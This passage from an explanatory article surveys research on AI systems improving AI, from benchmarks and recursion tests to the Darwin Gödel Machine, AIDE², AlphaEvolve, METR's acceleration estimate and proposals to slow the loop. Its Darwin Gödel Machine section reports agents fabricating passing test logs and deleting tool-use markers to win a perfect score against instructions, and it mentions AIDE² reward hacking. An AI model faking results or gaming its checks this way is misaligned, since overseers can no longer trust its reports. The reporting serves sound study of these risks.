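That doesn't prove that changing the learning procedure caused the higher scores. More reasoning effort raised the share of such submissions from 8% to 64% and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196, so it may have raised each independently. Comparing the two kinds of submission from the same model, at the same effort and on the same project, would help separate these effects. The group of 122 also includes submissions that changed only the data, so fewer than half of the agents' submissions contained a new learning algorithm.

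| Decision | PostTrainBench | AI4AI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| When to start | Researchers start the job; the agent starts each training run | Researchers start the job; the agent starts its trial runs |
| What goal | Researchers choose the test | Researchers choose the project and the measure |
| What data | The agent finds or writes it | The project supplies it; the agent may change how the code uses it |
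| What method | The agent | The agent |
| How to check the result | The agent tests its models; researchers run the final test | The agent uses a quick test; researchers use a separate evaluation |
| Whether to release it | The agent chooses which model to submit | The agent submits code; fixed rules select the model |

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Benchmarks leave out much of what researchers do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents used within the company completed unaided an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes these as delegated tasks. Researchers decide what to delegate, so the figure doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of all research. The figure could also rise because researchers learn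 which tasks to delegate, or fall because they start to delegate harder ones.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks in writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. An agent that can monitor a run reliably would have stopped Opus 4.5's 15-hour job early. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the highest use at $23,000. By comparison, Opus 4.6's fees for all 28 PostTrainBench jobs totaled $600 to $750.

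METR, an outside evaluation group, has examined public models for the same kinds of ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

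## Does an improved system get better at improving itself?

The agents in PostTrainBench train small models that never take over the agents' work, whereas in a recursive loop the result of one round must help with the next. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumed that it would help, and since 2025 researchers have been able to test that assumption on working systems.

### A test for recursion

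Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own harness and gains 10 points on a scale that has no maximum. The improved agent then rewrites the harness again and gains 5 points, then 2.5. If each gain is a fixed multiple $r$ of the one before, and $r$ is below one, the total approaches

$$10+10r+10r^2+\dots=\frac{10}{1-r}$$

With $r=0.5$, the total gain stays below 20 points however many rounds the agent completes, and faster rounds only bring it close to that limit sooner. With $r=1$, every round adds 10 points and the total grows without limit. With $r=1.1$, each round adds more than the last, and the twentieth adds about 61 points.

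The ratio combines two effects, because the agent may have become a better improver while the remaining improvements have become harder to find. A *recursion test*, in which the old and new improvers each work on a copy of the same system with the same budget, separates them. Suppose that, starting from the improved system, the new improver gains 5 points and the old one would have gained only 4. Then

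$$r=\frac{5}{10}=\frac{5}{4}\times\frac{4}{10}$$

The factor 5/4 is the result of the recursion test and means the new improver is 25% better than the old one. The factor 4/10 shows how much harder the gains have become. This agent passes the test, but its total gain never exceeds 20 points. To keep $r$ at one, the new improver would have to be 2.5 times as good as the old one.

The old improver must also have caused the new one's skill. If engineers install a better language model between rounds, the new version may pass the test easily, but the loop did not cause that success.

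### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who designed the Gödel machine in 2003, named it after Kurt Gödel, whose theorems rely on statements that refer to themselves. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its surroundings, and with a utility function $U$ that scores how well it does. While it works, it also searches for a proof that

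$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{rewrite now}]>\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{keep the current code and go on searching}]$$

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only if it finds a proof that rewriting now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The comparison accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting would not be better. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs, which makes the design fully recursive.

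Nobody can use this design for a system like the email router. Before adding a spelling corrector, the router would need a proof about the emails customers will send next month and how its 8 billion weights will respond to them. No one has axioms for either. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the need for such proofs an impractical assumption. The guarantee would also be only as good as the utility function. If that function counted emails sent to any department, right or wrong, the router could prove that a change was an improvement even though it made routing less accurate.

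Researchers have therefore replaced proofs with experiments. The program makes a change, runs some tests and keeps the change if the results are good. This works even for code that nobody can reason about formally. But a change can pass the tests by luck, and a program that can edit its own code may find a way to fake the results.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave an agent access to its own Python code. In each round, the best version so far reviewed the results of all earlier versions, chose one improvement and programmed it. Software then tested the new version. Test scores counted for half of a version's ranking, and cost and speed for a quarter each. The weights of the agent's language models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change.

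The main test was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in open-source software. The first version solved 17% of the tasks, and the best of the next 15 solved 53%. The whole run cost about $7,000. At the start, the agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon wrote itself tools that edit a few lines. In round 9, it added a program that finds where a function is defined.

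The rise from 17% to 53% is far too large to be luck, but luck probably contributed to the exact final score. The agent scored 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14, and a score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 points. The agent had also studied its results on these same tasks when it chose what to change, so they weren't a held-out test.

On reasoning problems, the agent found little to improve. OpenAI's o3-mini alone scored 87% on competition maths and 79% on graduate-level science questions, while the agent built around it averaged 76% across the two. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some added steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well. Rewriting the code around a model can help by adding tools it lacks, but gains very little once the model itself is what limits performance.

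A better coding agent should also be better at programming its next improvement, and Robeyns and colleagues hope the gains compound this way. They didn't run the recursion test, which would give the first and last versions the same agent to improve.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Always building on the best version can lead to a dead end. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI developed in 2025 with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes the procedure. The first agent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its weights frozen, and has tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picks a parent from the archive. The parent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to produce a child.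 The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

The developers also ran the search with parts of the method removed. Polyglot is a second coding test, with tasks in several programming languages:

| Version of the search | Best score on SWE-bench Verified | Best score on 50 Polyglot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before the search | 20% | 14% |
| Full method | 50% | 38% |
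| The first agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| High scorers are always the parents | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the closest any of these harness-rewriting systems has come to a recursion test. The search gained 19 points on SWE-bench when the first agent made every change and 30 points, or 1.6 times as much, when improved agents made the changes. This is evidence that the later agents were better at making improvements.

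This evidence isn't conclusive, though. On Polyglot the difference is five tasks out of 50, barely more than one standard error. Chance can also affect how well a search does. Two agents in the SWE-bench run both tried to add finer-grained editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. Running each kind of search several times would show how much of the 11-point gap is chance. A cleaner test would give the first and the final agent the same fresh agent to improve.

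Li and colleagues point to another sign that the improvers got better. In the full search, 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. But the figure was also 32.5% in the search without an archive, where the improver did change, so self-improvement alone can't explain the difference.

The gains carried over to tests that weren't used in the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot test, about double the first agent's 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. Sakana AI also reports that an agent developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the original when it ran on other language models.

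The system sometimes cheated. In one case an agent wrote a log of passing test results without running the tests. The log then became part of its context, and it went on as though its code worked. The researchers asked the system to reduce this kind of fabrication, and scored it using markers that showed when an agent had really used a tool. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers, despite an instruction not to. People noticed because the archive records every change.

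### Why a high score does not predict good descendants

Sakana AI argues that an agent which scores better on coding tests has also become better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only weak support for it. Two earlier systems choose parents using measures based on an agent's own scores, and these measures had correlations of between 0.27 and 0.44 with how well the agent's descendants eventually did. The correlations may be weak partly because a score on a few dozen tasks is noisy. But an agent can also score well through a trick that doesn't help later versions, while a mediocre one may have tidied its code in a way that makes later changes easy.

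Their own system therefore rates an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks solved in } a\text{'s clade}}{\text{tasks attempted in } a\text{'s clade}}$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 5 and 4. Agent B solves only 9, but its two children solve 12 each. A has the better score (60% against 45%), but B's clade (B and its children) has solved 33 of 60 tasks and A's only 21, so the system would usually have B produce the next child. The system draws a random number for each clade from the range that the results so far make plausible, and the agent whose clade gets the highest number produces the next child. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it still has a chance of being picked.

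The clade measure's correlations with long-run success were 0.63 and 0.78. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The search also used 2.4 times fewer CPU-hours, which is more convincing than the higher score because the lead was only two tasks out of 60. The weights of the language model, GPT-5 mini, did not change. With the larger GPT-5 and a different set of SWE-bench tasks, the agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agent.

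Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, also prove that a system which knew each clade's true value could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes a simplified setting where only the final agent's score matters and searching for proofs uses no resources. The second assumption removes the difficulty that made the original Gödel machine impractical.

A clade's results still can't replace the recursion test. Child agents inherit their parent's code, so a clade may do well because it started from a better agent, even if none of its members is better at making improvements.

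### AIDE²

The company Weco instead built AIDE², a system that improves a program whose own job is to improve other programs. That program is a research agent that tries changes to machine-learning programs and keeps the ones that raise a score, much like Karpathy's autoresearch. An outer loop rewrites the agent. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that Weco announced the result on 14 July 2026 as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. After eight days and about 100 steps of the outer loop, the rewritten agent beat a harness that experts had tuned by hand for two years. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) adds that the comparison used held-out benchmarks.

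The outer loop scored each version of the research agent on a measure hidden from the agent, which seems to have reduced its reward hacking. According to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), the rate of reward hacking fell from 63% to a still high 34% over seven versions, though nobody had set that as a goal.

Because the research agent's job is to improve programs, its score is more relevant to recursion than a score for fixing bugs. The new research agent did better than the old one at improving other programs, which is half of the recursion test. The other half would be to let the old and new agents each run the outer loop, and compare the research agents they write. AIDE², like the other systems here, rewrites a harness and trains no new weights.

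### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

A model can take part in a self-improvement loop without directly changing any weights, by speeding up the code that trains later models. Google DeepMind described an example in May 2025, a system called AlphaEvolve in which Gemini models propose changes to programs, automatic tests score the results, and an evolutionary search builds on the best versions. One of these programs multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up the multiplication that made the program 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

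The difference between 23% and 1% comes from *Amdahl's law*. If a share $f$ of a job becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

AlphaEvolve made the routine 1.23 times as fast and this cut training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken up about 5% of training time. Even making it instant would have shortened training by only about 5%. Training that finishes 1% sooner shortens the wait for the next Gemini, and so for the next AlphaEvolve, by at most 1%. The loop exists, but the gain from this single result is far too small to sustain growth.

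| Decision | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve on Gemini's training code |
|---|---|---|
| When to start | Researchers start the search; software starts each round | Engineers |
| What goal | Researchers choose the benchmark | Engineers choose which code to speed up |
| What data | Researchers choose the tasks; the agent reads its own logs | Engineers choose the test inputs |
| What method | The agent decides what to change in its own code | Gemini models write the new code |
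| How to check the result | Fixed code runs the benchmark | Automatic tests of correctness and speed |
| Whether to release it | A fixed rule admits working agents to the archive | Engineers |

### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a much broader loop, in which Claude models do a growing share of the work of building later ones. The essay uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says of that stage, "We are not there yet".

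One of Anthropic's regular tests resembles a recursion test. Each new model gets the same program for training a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Mythos Preview is clearly better at this kind of improvement than Opus 4, but the test can't show how much of that gain is due to Opus 4, because Anthropic's engineers built Mythos Preview with help from earlier Claude models.

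By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and a typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that by September, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

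Choosing what to work on is still mainly a human job. In an April 2026 project, Claude agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

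Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Using only cases where the researcher had made a mistake favored the model. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the same judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

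### Has progress sped up?

If AI is helping to build better AI, models should be improving faster than before. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for this speedup, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main figure at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

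The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

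A doubled pace shows that AI speeds up AI development, but a comparison of two periods can't show whether the speedup compounds, with each new model raising the pace again, or happened only once. METR looked for obstacles that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year and found no obvious ones. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

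### Algorithms and computing power

How far the loop can run depends partly on where progress comes from. If better models mostly required bigger training runs, faster research would help little, because chips and power stations take years to build. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have mattered more in recent years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train. That upper limit is still about 100 million times what the email router's $6 job took. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

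AI systems that do research could supply better algorithms. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to a summary of his remarks in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An agent that writes an experiment ten times as fast still has to wait for the GPUs to run it. Amdahl's law applies here too, as it does at Anthropic, which reports that its staff now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

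*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from before METR's assessment, estimated that AI sped up engineering by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one source of progress. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, readers applied similar reasoning to the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double the output of code and other work. Code output rose eightfold, so much of the extra code probably matters less than what people used to write by hand.

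### Forecasts and doubts

Anthropic thinks AI development will most likely become largely automated while people continue to set its direction, but it considers full automation plausible. It argues that the need for human judgement may not prevent this, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It adds that judgement may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

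Other companies expect something similar. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although ABC News reports that it doesn't regard rapid recursive self-improvement as necessarily a goal. Elon Musk said in March that people are "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improves its Grok models. A start-up called Recursive has signed a $410 million cloud computing deal to run its automated research system. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, says in the announcement from Amazon (2026) that the company's advantage "will compound".

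Some outside observers expect full recursive self-improvement sooner than that. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's figures to mean that it could be less than a year away, and fears that it would probably kill everyone. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found that research could be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from 26% assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the first quarter, which seems unlikely if choosing problems is the last task to be automated.

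In a September 2026 survey, Wu and colleagues concluded that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that existing studies don't show that self-improvement reliably accelerates. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a mild form of recursion has gone on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. In his view, attempts to have AI train better AI have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

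A new training method can also cause a one-time increase in the pace of AI progress without any self-improvement loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

The survey and METR's assessment can both be right. Wu and colleagues reviewed published experiments, most of which involve far less computing power than a leading company has, while METR examined one such company from the inside. The disagreement is mostly about what happens next, which depends on two rates that nobody has measured well: how quickly each generation of models becomes better at research, and how quickly the remaining discoveries become harder to make.

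### Proposals to slow the loop

Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A credible pause would need several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Compliance would be difficult to check because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. As a first step towards outside scrutiny, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power.

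Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees problems with this measure. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, so a company could stay under the limit and still make its models more capable in later stages of training.

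Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the computing power that goes into the self-improvement loop. In their example, the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and just over half goes to serving customers. They argue that auditors could verify such figures to within about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. They also discuss *deployment lags*, which would require a company to wait before using a new model in its own research.
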